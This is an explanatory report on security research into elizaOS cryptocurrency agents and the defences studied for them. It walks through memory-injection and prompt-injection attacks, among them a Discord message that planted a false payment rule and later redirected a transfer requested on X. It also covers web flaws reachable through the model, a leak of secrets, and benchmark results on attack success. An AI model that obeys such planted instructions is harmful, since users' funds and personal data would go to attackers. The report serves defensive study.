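# Security research on Eliza agents and Shaw Walters's responses

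## How an Eliza agent remembers conversations and moves money

elizaOS is an open-source framework for building AI agents: programs in which a large language model reads incoming messages and decides what other software should do about them. Shaw Walters created it, and the event site Sched lists Walters as founder of Eliza Labs, the company behind the framework. The code repository dates from 9 July 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and the project went by the name ai16z until January 2025. In the same month Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *Eliza*, set out the design, with Walters as joint first author. Security researchers had practical reasons to study this framework. Anyone can read and run the code, and many people do: by May 2026 the repository had 18,283 stars (users' bookmarks) and 5,509 forks (developers' own copies). Its agents also trade. Patlan, Sheng and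 colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, the Princeton University and Sentient Foundation team that diverted a user's transfer with planted text, put the assets that Eliza agents managed at more than $25 million. The project's own paper offers a much larger number, over $20 billion on 1 January 2025, but that is the combined market value of partner projects that used the framework, and it gives no measure of what their agents could spend.

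Eliza agents move cryptocurrency, which is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together with no bank in charge. A wallet has an address, which anyone can pay into, and a private key, a secret number that signs outgoing payments. Anyone who can use the key can spend the money. The security risk is that a stranger who can only talk to an Eliza agent might get it to use the key for them.

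### From a message to a transfer

Suppose a user, Bob, asks an agent on X to send 0.01 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a friend's address. In the early-2025 design that Gao and colleagues describe, Bob's message arrives through a client, a connector for one platform such as Discord, X or Telegram. The runtime, the framework's core program, then assembles the context, which is everything the language model receives when selecting an action. Components called providers add live data such as the time, the wallet balance or market prices. A character file supplies the agent's personality and background knowledge, and the database supplies earlier conversation.

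The model reads all this and picks an action, a named operation such as a transfer or a swap of one token for another. Each action has a list of alternative names so that loosely worded requests can still match it. The sample swap action, for example, also goes by TOKEN_SWAP and TRADE_TOKENS. A plugin, an add-on that holds the credentials for its own task, then carries out the action. Afterwards, components called evaluators can extract facts from the conversation and store them as long-term memory.

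Patlan and colleagues put the same process in a short formula. The context at a given moment is

*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*)

where *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is outside data, *k* is the fixed knowledge that the developer provides and *h* is the stored history of interactions. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given *c*, and the agent performs the likeliest one. The new exchange then joins *h*, and so becomes part of the context for later decisions. Nothing in the formula stands for who has the right to order a payment. If the surrounding code does not check this, the model has to work it out from the text, and some of that text may come from people with an interest in misleading it.

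### What the model controls without the key

The private key never enters the model's context, so a user cannot get the model to reveal it. According to an appendix in the conference version of Patlan and colleagues' paper, the Ethereum plugin manages the Ethereum key, the Discord plugin holds only the Discord credentials, and the model issues high-level commands that invoke one or the other. This separation held up in the team's experiments, though a later flaw leaked secrets.

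Even without access to the key, the model can direct a payment, because the plugin gets the amount and recipient from it. In the sample code from elizaOS's current *Developer Guide* for its Ethereum plugin, the plugin gives the model the recent messages and wallet information and prompts it for the amount, recipient, token and chain. The code then checks that the recipient is a valid address, executes the transfer and reports the result. This check catches a mistyped address but not a valid one belonging to an attacker. An earlier check, which determines whether the transfer action is available, tests only whether a wallet key is configured, not who is requesting the transfer.

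According to elizaOS's *EVM Plugin* page, the plugin sets no spending limits and "any action the LLM selects will execute". (EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs programs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains.) The page recommends configuring the character carefully, which means writing better instructions for the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

Gao and colleagues had asked for more than that in their 2025 paper. They called robust validation essential for actions with money at stake, and thorough red teaming, in which developers attack their own agent to find its weaknesses, paramount. Outside the model, their sample swap code also checks a trust score and refuses a trade if the score is below a threshold. But that score rates tokens and the people who recommend them, so it would not help Bob, whose problem would be the destination of an ordinary transfer.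 The paper also leaves most of the validation and red teaming to whoever builds the agent. One of its three design principles is "Roughness is better", a preference for simple and slightly incomplete solutions that save a small team's time.

Developers who did write checks could not always be sure what the checks did. elizaOS's project digest, *Fact Briefing* (2025), records users asking that February why an action's code still ran after its validation step had returned "false".

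### One memory for everyone

A language model keeps no record between requests, so an agent needs storage outside the model to follow a conversation. The version of elizaOS that the Princeton and Sentient team tested kept its entire conversation history, across sessions, users and applications, in an external database. The history survived reboots and redeployments. All platforms shared it, so a remark on Discord could be part of the context for a reply on X.

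The shared memory was a deliberate feature, because many of these agents serve a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a community that holds funds in common and votes on how to use them. When members debate a proposal or a trading strategy, an agent with a common memory can remind them of earlier decisions, point out where opinion is converging and refer to past events that newer members missed. It can also use what one member taught it to answer another. Patlan and colleagues argue that such agents would struggle to support group decisions without shared memory, and they name two other crypto platforms with a similar structure, Zerebro and Game by Virtuals. They cite peak market values, about $2.59 billion in the case of elizaOS, as evidence of the feature's importance, but those values reflect demand for the tokens and don't establish that memory was the reason for it.

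Letting every member of a channel read and write the agent's memory is useful, but it also lets any stranger in the channel add false entries. Neither elizaOS nor the model verified where a stored entry had come from, and the model could not tell a fabricated record of a past conversation from a real one.

The software has since changed. Plugins moved out of the main repository in February 2025, and elizaOS's *Architecture* page now describes a plugin as a bundle of actions, providers and services (its connections to outside systems). The change to memory retrieval matters more for security. As of May 2026, elizaOS's *Memory and State* page describes memories that each have identifiers for their author, room and "world". A Discord channel or Telegram chat is a room, and a Discord server is a world, according to elizaOS's account of message flow. To build the context, the sample code fetches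 the latest messages from the current room only, 32 by default, and drops any that would exceed a length limit. If retrieval works as described, a hostile message in a Discord channel would not appear in the recent history for a request on X.

It would still turn up for everyone else in the channel, and there are other ways for it to travel:

- The agent saves each message before it decides whether to respond, according to elizaOS's *Complete Developer Guide*, so a message that it ignores enters the memory all the same.
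- An evaluator extracts "facts" from conversations and stores them separately from the messages. The sample code for looking up learned knowledge searches without any restriction to a room.
- Sample code in elizaOS's *Memory & State* guide has the model summarise messages more than a week old and then deletes the originals. The summary is stored without its contributors' names, so a false instruction that survived the summarising would lose the one label that showed who wrote it.

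The same guide includes a clean-up routine that deletes messages after 30 days. This would limit how long a planted message lasts, but not how long the agent keeps facts it has already extracted from that message. The documentation also lists user roles, but the model receives them only as part of its context, and the sample transfer code does not check them. Running agents may differ from the documentation and example code, so repeating the cross-platform attack on the current version would provide better evidence.

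### Prompt injection and memory injection

Patlan and colleagues call any attack that inserts hostile text into the context to make an otherwise unlikely action likely "context manipulation". These attacks differ in which part of the context they alter.

Prompt injection places hostile instructions in a user's message or in outside data that the agent reads. The direct form alters *p*, as when someone tells the agent to ignore its rules and send money. The indirect form alters *d* by putting the instruction in a web page, document or social media reply that the agent retrieves during another task. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language models.

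Memory injection alters *h*, the stored history. An attacker who has gained write access to the database can edit the records directly. An attacker without that access can send the agent an ordinary message containing a false record or rule, which the framework stores with the rest of the conversation. This indirect method begins as a prompt injection and uses the same channels, but memory injection differs from prompt injection in when it acts and whom it affects.

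A prompt injection usually aims at an immediate result. If a stranger asks the agent for money in a reply on X and the agent pays, the attack is over within one exchange, and whoever funded the wallet bears the loss. If the agent refuses, the attacker has to try again. A memory injection should cause little or no reaction when it arrives. For example, a stranger might post some harmless chat on Tuesday that includes a rule that all payments must go to a certain address. The agent answers the chat. On Friday, Bob asks for his transfer, the framework retrieves the rule along with the rest of the history, and the model fills in the stranger's address. Bob's message contains nothing hostile, so a filter on incoming requests would not block it. Every later user who asks for a transfer is exposed in the same way for as long as the entry remains in the store and the framework keeps retrieving it.

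d’Oleire Uquillas, in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, Princeton's account of the research for general readers, compares this to gaslighting, since the agent acts on a past that never happened. The comparison conveys the delay well. It conveys less well that the person deceived and the person robbed are different: the agent has the false memory, and Bob loses the money.

### Why a wrong transfer costs more on a blockchain

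Once a blockchain network has confirmed a transfer, no one can reverse it the way a bank can often reverse a fraudulent card payment. Only the recipient can send the money back, and when an agent has been manipulated, the recipient is the attacker. Patlan and colleagues therefore describe these losses as immediate and permanent.

An error rate that would be tolerable in a chatbot can be serious when payments can't be refunded. An agent that makes a thousand transfers of $100 and misdirects one in a hundred loses $1,000. Monitoring that detects an error afterward can protect later users but can't recover the money, so any safeguard for the payment itself has to work before the plugin signs the transaction.

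In the elizaOS guide's sample code, the plugin instead executes the transfer first and then sends the user a message with the amount and address, so Bob might not see the wrong destination until after his money has gone there. The sample has no confirmation step, but a developer can add one, and Gao and colleagues list human involvement among the features the framework supports. elizaOS recommends that owners give the agent a dedicated wallet with limited funds, which limits the loss to the balance in that wallet.

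## Attacks and flaws found in the elizaOS software

In early 2025 Patlan and colleagues set up their own Eliza agent, gave it a wallet and tried to make it pay the wrong person. They first posted the results in March 2025 as *AI Agents in Cryptoland*, which the International Association for Cryptologic Research listed among its own reports on 21 March. The team later retitled the paper *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, revised it in July 2025 and published it in the pre-proceedings of the Financial Cryptography 2026 conference. The conference version's case study omits two experiments described in the preprint: a plain request for money on X and a direct edit of an agent's database.

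### A plain request on X

The agent posted on X under the name Jos, and its task was to post and engage with replies. It had elizaOS's X client, the Ethereum plugin and a wallet on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value. One reply asked it in ordinary words, with no claim to authority, to send 0.001 ETH to the writer's other account, and the agent did. The researchers then made the same request for Ethereum's main network, and the agent sent real ETH worth about $2.

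Patlan and colleagues next rewrote the agent's instructions. They put tags around everything that came from X, told the model to treat the tagged text as data, and warned it against acting on requests to move funds. This stopped the attack in some conditions. But if the bot's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, such as a direct call to the agent's programming interface, none of the prompt-based defences on X blocked a stranger's request. The owner's transfer was in the shared history, so the model had a successful example to follow and treated the new request the same way. Ordinary use of the wallet could therefore defeat the defence without anyone planting anything in the history.

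### From Discord to X

Memory injection produces the same effect deliberately. Patlan and colleagues recorded their main demonstration on 4 March 2025, and it went as follows:

1. On Discord, an attacker posts a single message. Most of it imitates the agent's stored conversation history, including an invented rule about where payments must go and invented replies in which the agent accepts the rule. The message ends with a harmless question about flowers.
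2. The agent answers the question about flowers and does not react to the rest.
3. elizaOS saves the whole message in the database that all platforms share.
4. On X, a different account asks the agent to send 0.001 test ETH to an address.
5. elizaOS retrieves the recent history, the false entry included. The model follows the rule as though it had agreed to it earlier, and fills in the attacker's address.
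6. The Ethereum plugin signs the transfer, and the agent posts a confirmation on X.

A transfer request on Discord itself had been misdirected in the same way just before. The Sepolia ledger publicly records the transfer on X, so there is little doubt that the attack worked.

In its reply on X, the agent gave the attacker's address and insisted that it was the right one, so an attentive user would have seen the problem, though too late to stop the payment. A false rule can be less conspicuous, and it can change something other than the recipient. The conference version opens with a diagram in which the planted entry is an instruction to copy trades at 50 times leverage. The user asks for an ordinary copy of someone's trade and gets a cheerful confirmation, while the agent opens a position 50 times the size of the user's stake. A 2% price move against that position would wipe out the stake.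 The published transaction record is for the simple transfer, however, so the leveraged trade is better read as an illustration.

The screenshots also show that the Discord exchange took place at 8:59 pm and the request on X at 9:00 pm. The demonstration therefore shows that a false entry can cross from one platform to another, but not how long it lasts. The researchers base their argument for persistence on the design of the shared database. Newer messages could push a planted one out of the recent history within the hour in a busy community, while it could stay for weeks in a quiet one. A successful run also doesn't show how often the attack works, which is why the team built a benchmark, CrAIBench.

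According to the conference version, elizaOS as supplied kept the private key away from the model and blocked many simple prompt injections. The framework also logs failed attempts in its history, which may make the agent harder to fool with the same attempt again. These findings are hard to reconcile with the preprint, in which an undisguised request for money succeeded on two networks. The conference version doesn't give the number of injections blocked, and the outcome may have depended on the wording or the model.

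The software's handling of history failed because nothing verified where the false entry had come from. Patlan and colleagues conclude that elizaOS should check the integrity and origin of stored memories before it authorises any action.

### Writing to the database directly

The attacker in the Discord demonstration needed only permission to post. In the preprint, Patlan and colleagues also test an attacker who can edit the agent's database. They used a helper agent for Cosmos, a family of linked blockchains, and added an instruction to its stored memory to send future token transfers to a different address. When a user then made a valid transfer request on a test network, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker.

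In the conference version, the team drops this experiment and declines to evaluate direct database access, on the grounds that it assumes a more powerful attacker than the one the paper studies. That seems the right emphasis, since someone who can write to an agent's memory can obviously give it false memories. The hard part is gaining that access, which the Cosmos test did not attempt.

The researchers give reasons to think attackers could get in. Many Eliza agents keep their data with online hosting services, where a configuration mistake or a stolen password could open the database. They also cite earlier work on the Virtuals platform, whose agents had character files that outsiders could alter to promote fraudulent tokens. An edited memory would be harder to notice than an edited character file, because it can leave the agent's behavior unchanged until a particular kind of request arrives.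 If several agents share a database, one compromised agent could also pass false entries to the others.

### Zellic's two web flaws

In March 2025 Zellic, a firm that audits blockchain software, described two kinds of flaw in the elizaOS code around the language model. An outsider could make the agent read files on its host machine (local file inclusion) or contact services inside the host's private network (server-side request forgery). Zellic had expected AI agents to bring new bugs but instead found "old bugs in disguise". Web developers had known about both kinds for years, but exploiting them through a language model was new.

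The X client was vulnerable to both. When the agent replies to a post, the model returns a structured record containing the reply text and an action. The client's sending function also accepted a list of attachments in that record and opened any file or web address on the list. The template did not call for attachments, but the model processes the incoming post before it writes the record, so a hostile post could cause it to add some.

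If the attachment was a file on the host, the client read it and uploaded it to X. X accepts only a few types of attachment, mainly images, so most files would not have appeared in a public reply, but their contents would still have left the machine. If the attachment was a web address, the client fetched it from inside the host's network, where services often trust any machine that can reach them. Zellic's examples of such services are a local database and Amazon's cloud metadata service, which can give a program temporary credentials.

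The GitHub client also had a file-reading flaw. It reads every file in a code repository and adds the contents to the agent's knowledge. It followed symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, out of the repository and onto the host. An attacker could then ask the agent on X to recite its knowledge.

This qualifies the reassuring result about private keys. elizaOS keeps a key away from the model as long as only the plugin handles it. If a copy of the key is also in a settings file on the host, the GitHub client cannot distinguish that file from others and could load the key into the model's context. Zellic did not report anyone stealing a key this way, or say whether elizaOS had fixed the flaws. The firm sells security reviews and recommends them in the same newsletter, but it describes the faulty code in enough detail for a developer to check. A review can establish that a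 defect exists, but how many running agents it endangered depends on how their owners had set them up, for example on whether strangers could add files to a repository that the agent read.

### The secrets flaw of December 2025

On 10 December 2025, a member of the elizaOS team known as jin audited the code with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found that a stranger could get agents' secrets from an elizaOS server by requesting them. This was the most direct route to an agent's wallet, and it did not involve deceiving a model. elizaOS (2025) describes the discovery in its digest of that day's Discord discussion.

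An elizaOS server has a programming interface through which other software can list the agents and look up their settings. An access token can protect this interface, but the setup wizard did not prompt developers to create one, and a server without one accepted requests from anyone. On such a server, anyone could get an agent's private keys and its tokens for outside services with two ordinary web requests, one for the list of agents and one for the agent's record.

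elizaOS is meant to keep secrets in an encrypted part of each agent's settings, but a recent change had also copied the server's environment variables into the unencrypted part. The operating system passes these values to a program when it starts, and developers commonly use them for passwords and keys. A developer named Stan traced the fault to their own work, about two and a half weeks before the fix.

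The project's own deployment of an agent called otaku exposed raw private keys and OpenAI keys to the public internet until another team member, sayonara, made an emergency fix. The digest mentions no theft.

A leaked key is worse than a deceived agent in one respect, because the thief can sign transfers from any computer, which makes a spending limit or confirmation step in the agent's plugin useless. The leak could also have given an outsider the write access that direct memory injection requires, since developers often supply the address and password of the agent's database as an environment variable.

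The project's notes all date the flaw from version 1.6.4 but disagree on whether 1.6.5-alpha.8 was vulnerable. In its weekly announcement to users, elizaOS gave alpha.7 as the last vulnerable release and told everyone to install alpha.8 or later, but the Discord digest at one point lists alpha.8 as affected. The announcement is probably right, since elizaOS named alpha.8 as the release with the fix in both its update for developers and its strategy report of 11 December.

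In the developer update, the team suggested that users with database errors temporarily go back to version 1.6.4, although it also identified 1.6.4 as the version that introduced the security flaw. Anyone who did so without setting an access token risked exposing their keys again. The team also planned to make the token required by default, except in development, and to remove settings from the interface's responses about agents.

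The security company Aikido published two related advisories. *@elizaos/server is vulnerable to Protection Mechanism Failure* (2025), dated 29 December, describes a flaw in the server package, which encrypted an agent's secrets before merging in the environment variables, leaving those variables in plain text. An attacker would still need access to the place where the server stored or sent them, and Aikido rates the risk as medium. *@elizaos/cli is vulnerable to Insufficiently Protected Credentials* (2026) describes how the command-line tool could copy variables from a developer's terminal session into an agent's secrets, so a credential for an unrelated service might be stored with the agent. Aikido rates this risk as low.

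| Defect | Affected versions | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Server interface reveals secrets without a login (elizaOS) | 1.6.4 to 1.6.5-alpha.7 | 1.6.5-alpha.8 |
| Server encrypts secrets before adding environment variables (Aikido) | 1.0.0 to 1.6.5 | 1.7.0 |
| Command-line tool copies unrelated variables into agent secrets (Aikido) | 0.0.1 to 1.7.1 | 1.7.2 |

Aikido lists a far wider range of affected versions for the server package than the project does, most likely because they describe different faults. The wrong order of encryption may go back to version 1.0.0, while the open interface began to expose the unencrypted values only in 1.6.4. The developer update lists a correction to the encryption order as a separate change, which supports this reading. If so, a user who installed alpha.8 as instructed closed the public leak but may have kept some secrets in plain text until 1.7.0.

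### Whether anyone has lost money

Patlan and colleagues, Zellic, Aikido and the elizaOS team describe ways to take money or keys from an Eliza agent, but none of them reports a theft. One security vendor, PointGuard AI, claims in *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH* that attackers fed false memories to an Eliza agent until it sent them 55.5 ETH, but news reports from the time contradict this.

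The amount matches a loss on 18 March 2025 by aixbt, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), about 55 ETH left the bot's wallet. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* puts the loss at roughly 55.5 ETH. But The Block describes aixbt as built on Virtuals Protocol, a different platform, and neither outlet attributes the loss to elizaOS. The Princeton and Sentient team's test on Ethereum's main network moved 0.001 ETH out of the researchers' own bot. PointGuard AI's page describes its incident first as a demonstration by researchers and then as a breach by attackers, and has probably merged the two events.

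It isn't clear that anyone deceived aixbt. The bot's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. Its maintainer, known as 0rxbt, denied that the agent was tricked and blamed unauthorised access to the dashboard that controls it. The Block found that the bot had sent the money after two malicious replies, and noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical explanation. *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, combines both explanations, with the attacker using the dashboard to issue malicious prompts. That is plausible, but the entry is an AI-generated summary and adds no independent evidence.

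The bot's posts are weak evidence about its own workings, and Protos points out that the bot also seemed to misstate the loss as 30 ETH. The maintainer had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame the agent's judgement.

No theft from an Eliza agent has been confirmed, but that is only modest reassurance because such a theft would be hard to recognise. A blockchain would record the payment as a normal transfer signed with the correct key. It would show the amount and destination but not the message that led the model to send the money there, so only someone with the agent's logs could tell a planted memory from a simple mistake. To measure losses, researchers would have to compare users' requests with the resulting payments across many running agents, which they did not attempt in either the demonstrations or the code reviews.

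## Benchmark tests of memory attacks and of defences for agents with wallets

Without data on thefts from Eliza agents, the best available measure of the danger is how often attacks succeed in controlled tests. Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark, CrAIBench, by surveying elizaOS's plugins, picking out the actions that involve cryptocurrency, and writing tasks for agents to carry out in simulated environments. CrAIBench extends AgentDojo, an earlier test environment for prompt injection. Because it does not run elizaOS itself, its results show how language models behave when they handle money, not how often Eliza agents fail.

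### What CrAIBench measures

The benchmark has 166 user tasks and 685 injections, in three domains:

| Domain | User tasks | Injections | Example of a user's task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 32 | 64 | Withdraw the amount of ETH last staked | Turn staking withdrawals into deposits |
| Trading | 94 | 470 | Check the price of ETH and place an order | Swap ETH for a token called PHISH, citing a "security policy" |
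| DAO/NFT | 40 | 151 | Change a vote to "abstain" | Vote for a chosen proposal and skip confirmation |

Chain covers basic operations such as transfers and staking (locking up coins to earn rewards). DAO/NFT covers votes, proposals and NFTs (unique digital tokens). The attacks in Chain are blunt, those in Trading are persuasive enough to seem plausible in many tasks, and those in DAO/NFT are the most manipulative.

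Most tasks take several steps. An agent may have to read a file, look up a price and then place an order. A program then checks what changed in the environment, such as where the funds went. The team reports how often the agent completes the task without an attack (benign utility), how often it does so during an attack (utility under attack), and how often it does what the attacker wanted (attack success rate).

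The team used the same core attack text to compare prompt injection with memory injection. In the prompt injection runs, the text arrived in outside data, inside the wrapper that worked best in AgentDojo's tests. This wrapper addressed the model by name, mentioned the user's name and announced an important message. In the memory injection runs, the text followed a neutral line introducing it as a summary of past plans and actions, retrieved for the current task.

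Memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection on all four models tested: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. More capable models resisted both attacks better, but on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, memory injection still succeeded 55.1% of the time, while prompt injection almost never did. These results are dated, since all four models are several generations old.

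Some of the gap may come from how the attacks were worded. The prompt injection wrapper assumed a well-informed attacker, which should have made it more effective, but it used a conspicuous, published formula that newer models can learn to refuse. The line that introduced the planted memory, by contrast, described it as relevant.

### Warnings, detectors and retraining

The simplest defence is a better set of instructions. The default prompt in CrAIBench already included data tags like those the team had tried on X. A "secure" version also warned the model against harmful instructions from memory or tools, and a "confirmation" version told it to ask the user before any financial transaction. These prompts greatly weakened prompt injection. They gave some protection against the blunt memory injection attacks in Chain, but agents often went ahead in DAO/NFT even when their instructions required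 confirmation. The rule and the planted memory are both text input to the same model, and an attacker can write a memory that tells the agent to skip confirmation.

Patlan and colleagues then tested three detectors on an agent running GPT-4o. Llama PromptGuard 2 did best but still missed about half of the malicious memories. ProtectAI's detector missed somewhat more. DataSentinel raised false alarms on 40% of harmless user tasks and barely reduced the attack success rate. The researchers suggest that the detectors look for commands, whereas a planted memory reads like a record of something the agent has already agreed to.

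Two studies from July 2026 support that explanation. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) planted false memories in office assistants by email and calendar invitation. They asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injection, and it caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that DataSentinel missed about 92% of their attack emails.

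Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, did far better. Patlan and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model with public weights, and trained it on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. Each example included a short line of reasoning that led to the right action. They tested the result on 31 single-step tasks and 121 memory injections:

| Version of Qwen-2.5-14B | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
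|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9% | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| With a defensive prompt | 83.9% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.1% | 85.1% | 1.7% |

Of 121 attacks, 103 succeeded against the original model, 67 with the defensive prompt and 2 after fine-tuning. The prompt reduced successful attacks by about a third, but it also more than halved the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack. The apparent gain in benign utility from fine-tuning is a single task, from 26 to 27 out of 31. Removing the reasoning from the training examples raised the attack success rate to about 8.3%.

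In the first row, utility under attack and attack success add up to more than 100%, so the agent must have done both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 36 runs, even though the paper defines utility under attack as excluding harmful side effects. A user who checked only that the requested task was finished would have noticed nothing wrong in those runs.

Fine-tuning produced the most promising result in the paper but had the narrowest test, which used single-step tasks. These require one decision, while most of CrAIBench, like most real trading, requires a series of them. The 121 attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real thief would keep rewriting the planted text until something worked.

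### From a planted message to a changed decision

CrAIBench puts the poisoned memory straight into the model's prompt. The 55.1% is therefore the chance that the model obeys a false memory that is already in front of it. A complete attack has to get through two earlier steps:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(obeyed, if retrieved)

The version of elizaOS that the team attacked saved every message, so the first factor was close to 1. The second depended on how much other conversation had arrived since. If half of the planted messages were still in the recent history when someone asked for a transfer, an obedience rate of 55.1% would give a success rate of about 28%.

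The Princeton group's next study had the same limit. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) edited the stored plans and memories of two web-browsing agents running on GPT-4o, Browser-use and Agent-E, to make the agents send a user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. Even with defensive prompts, the best attacks succeeded 63% of the time on Browser-use and 46% on Agent-E, which checks each step against an overall plan. These attacks connected the user's task to the theft through a series of plausible steps. For example, an agent looking up a recipe would search for restaurants serving the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send the address to the attacker. Instructions unrelated to the task worked only 19% of the time on Browser-use.

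The 2026 studies start at an earlier stage of the attack, when the attacker still has to get a message into memory. Torres and colleagues tested their attack, GhostWriter, on five memory systems, each running with four language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. In one scenario, an email gives a new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. A false notice that a friend has a new wallet would work the same way. The systems stored about 98% of the planted messages, and the average activation rate, meaning how often a memory changed the agent's later behaviour, was about 60%. A standard AgentDojo prompt injection failed almost every time on three of the five systems, but worked 92% of the time on ExpeL, which stores past attempts as examples to follow.

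Zhang and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores a false memory, does not reveal this in its reply, and is affected by the memory in a later session. The team trained a small model, MemGhost, to write such emails by practising on an imitation agent. When agents checked email in the background, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked the agent to check email, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

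Five handwritten attacks never succeeded on either model, so a developer who tried only those would have concluded that both agents were safe. The 87.5% figure probably overstates the attack's effectiveness somewhat, because the team kept only cases in which the false memory, inserted by hand, had already misled OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. This removed 92 of 200 candidates.

When the user added "tell me what you checked and what actions you took", complete successes on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent's reply revealed the attack. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the reply and remove the entry.

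*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the victim would notice when a stored rule changed a later decision. In one of its 288 cases, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement. Once an agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model (GPT-5 or Gemini-2.5-Flash). On average, in 55.7% of cases the agent followed the attacker's rule, finished the user's task and showed no sign of trouble. The first task asks the agent to adopt a working convention, which makes storage easy, so these rates too measure obedience to a stored rule more than the chance of getting one stored. In a smaller test on Claude Haiku 5.5, an instruction hidden in a web page's image changed the later decision 40% of the time, against 2.5% with a clean image.

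The fullest account of the separate steps comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*. They gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, planted one hostile passage in the first task, and followed it through five memory systems. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Memory system | Runs in which the poison was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks in which it worked | The same, with an attack tuned to the system |
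|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti stored the poison almost every time but returned it in only a third of later tasks, so the design of the memory can matter as much as the choice of model. The results qualify CrAIBench's main finding. With the untuned attack, the hostile passage affected the task in which the agent first read it (21% to 25%) more than the average later task. Only the tuned attacks reversed this on all five systems.

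When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack worked in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none on Letta. Even a low rate is a risk for an agent with a wallet, because one bad payment is enough to do harm. On Memora, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs.

These 2026 tests show that false memories still mislead models much newer than those in CrAIBench, at rates that depend heavily on the memory system and the attacker's skill. None of the tests gave an agent a cryptocurrency wallet or used the most capable models of late 2026.

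### Controls for a wallet

If the model can't reliably recognise a false memory, the safeguard has to work even when the model is wrong. The bluntest option, which Patlan and colleagues discuss in their preprint, is to remove the plugin's ability to send funds, so that it can only receive them and report balances. This stops every unauthorised transfer, but it also stops the payments and trades that many people want such an agent to make.

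An address allow-list is enforced by code outside the model, which refuses to pay any address not on a fixed list. It would have stopped both the plain request on X and the Discord-to-X redirection, since the attacker's address would not have been on the list. It would not stop a planted memory from changing a vote, raising the leverage on a trade or swapping ETH for a worthless token through an approved exchange. Patlan and colleagues consider the restriction impractical for people who often pay new addresses. They also point out that an attacker may get access to the list or talk a user into adding an address. The agent should therefore not be able to edit the list.

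A spending cap limits the loss without having to identify the attack, so it also covers methods nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't prevent the first theft, and a planted memory can cause another every day. With a limit of $200 a day, a memory that goes unnoticed for ten days could cost $2,000. The cap has to apply to the whole wallet, because separate limits for each user would let an attacker steal more by opening more accounts. Under a cap, the agent can make only small payments on its own.

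**Confirmation on a separate channel** requires the wallet's owner to approve a payment through an email or phone notification before the plugin signs it. Code should write the notification from the transaction data, because a message written by the model could repeat an attacker's false claim. In the Discord-to-X demonstration, the agent insisted that the attacker's address was the right one. The request has to go to the owner and not just to whoever asked for the transfer, because in the plain attack on X the thief asked for it. This would stop most of the attacks described here, provided that the owner reads the details. Patlan and colleagues call manual confirmation a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. Limiting it to new addresses and payments above a cap would preserve much of the automation and reduce the number of notifications the owner might approve without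 reading.

Checks on the origin of memories address the cause of these attacks, and they could protect votes and trades as well as payments. Torres and colleagues built a version called AM-Sentry. Before the agent stores a memory, a language model scores it on points such as who sent it, whether it gives instructions and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Fixed formulas turn the scores into a decision, and a second model looks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. Another screen checks memories when the agent retrieves them. The strictest version cut average attack success to below 12% on three of the models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, with only a small loss in the quality of the agent's answers. The team did not test AM-Sentry against attackers who knew about it.

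The origin of an instruction is also harder to judge in a Discord channel than in an office inbox. An office assistant has one owner, whose instructions can override everyone else's. An Eliza agent that serves a DAO is supposed to learn from many people, so its developer has to decide whose messages may set rules about money. This requires roles and permissions, the kind of access control that Walters favours. The agent would lose little autonomy, since it could still remember everyone's opinions on a proposal, but members could no longer change how it handles payments simply by telling it to.

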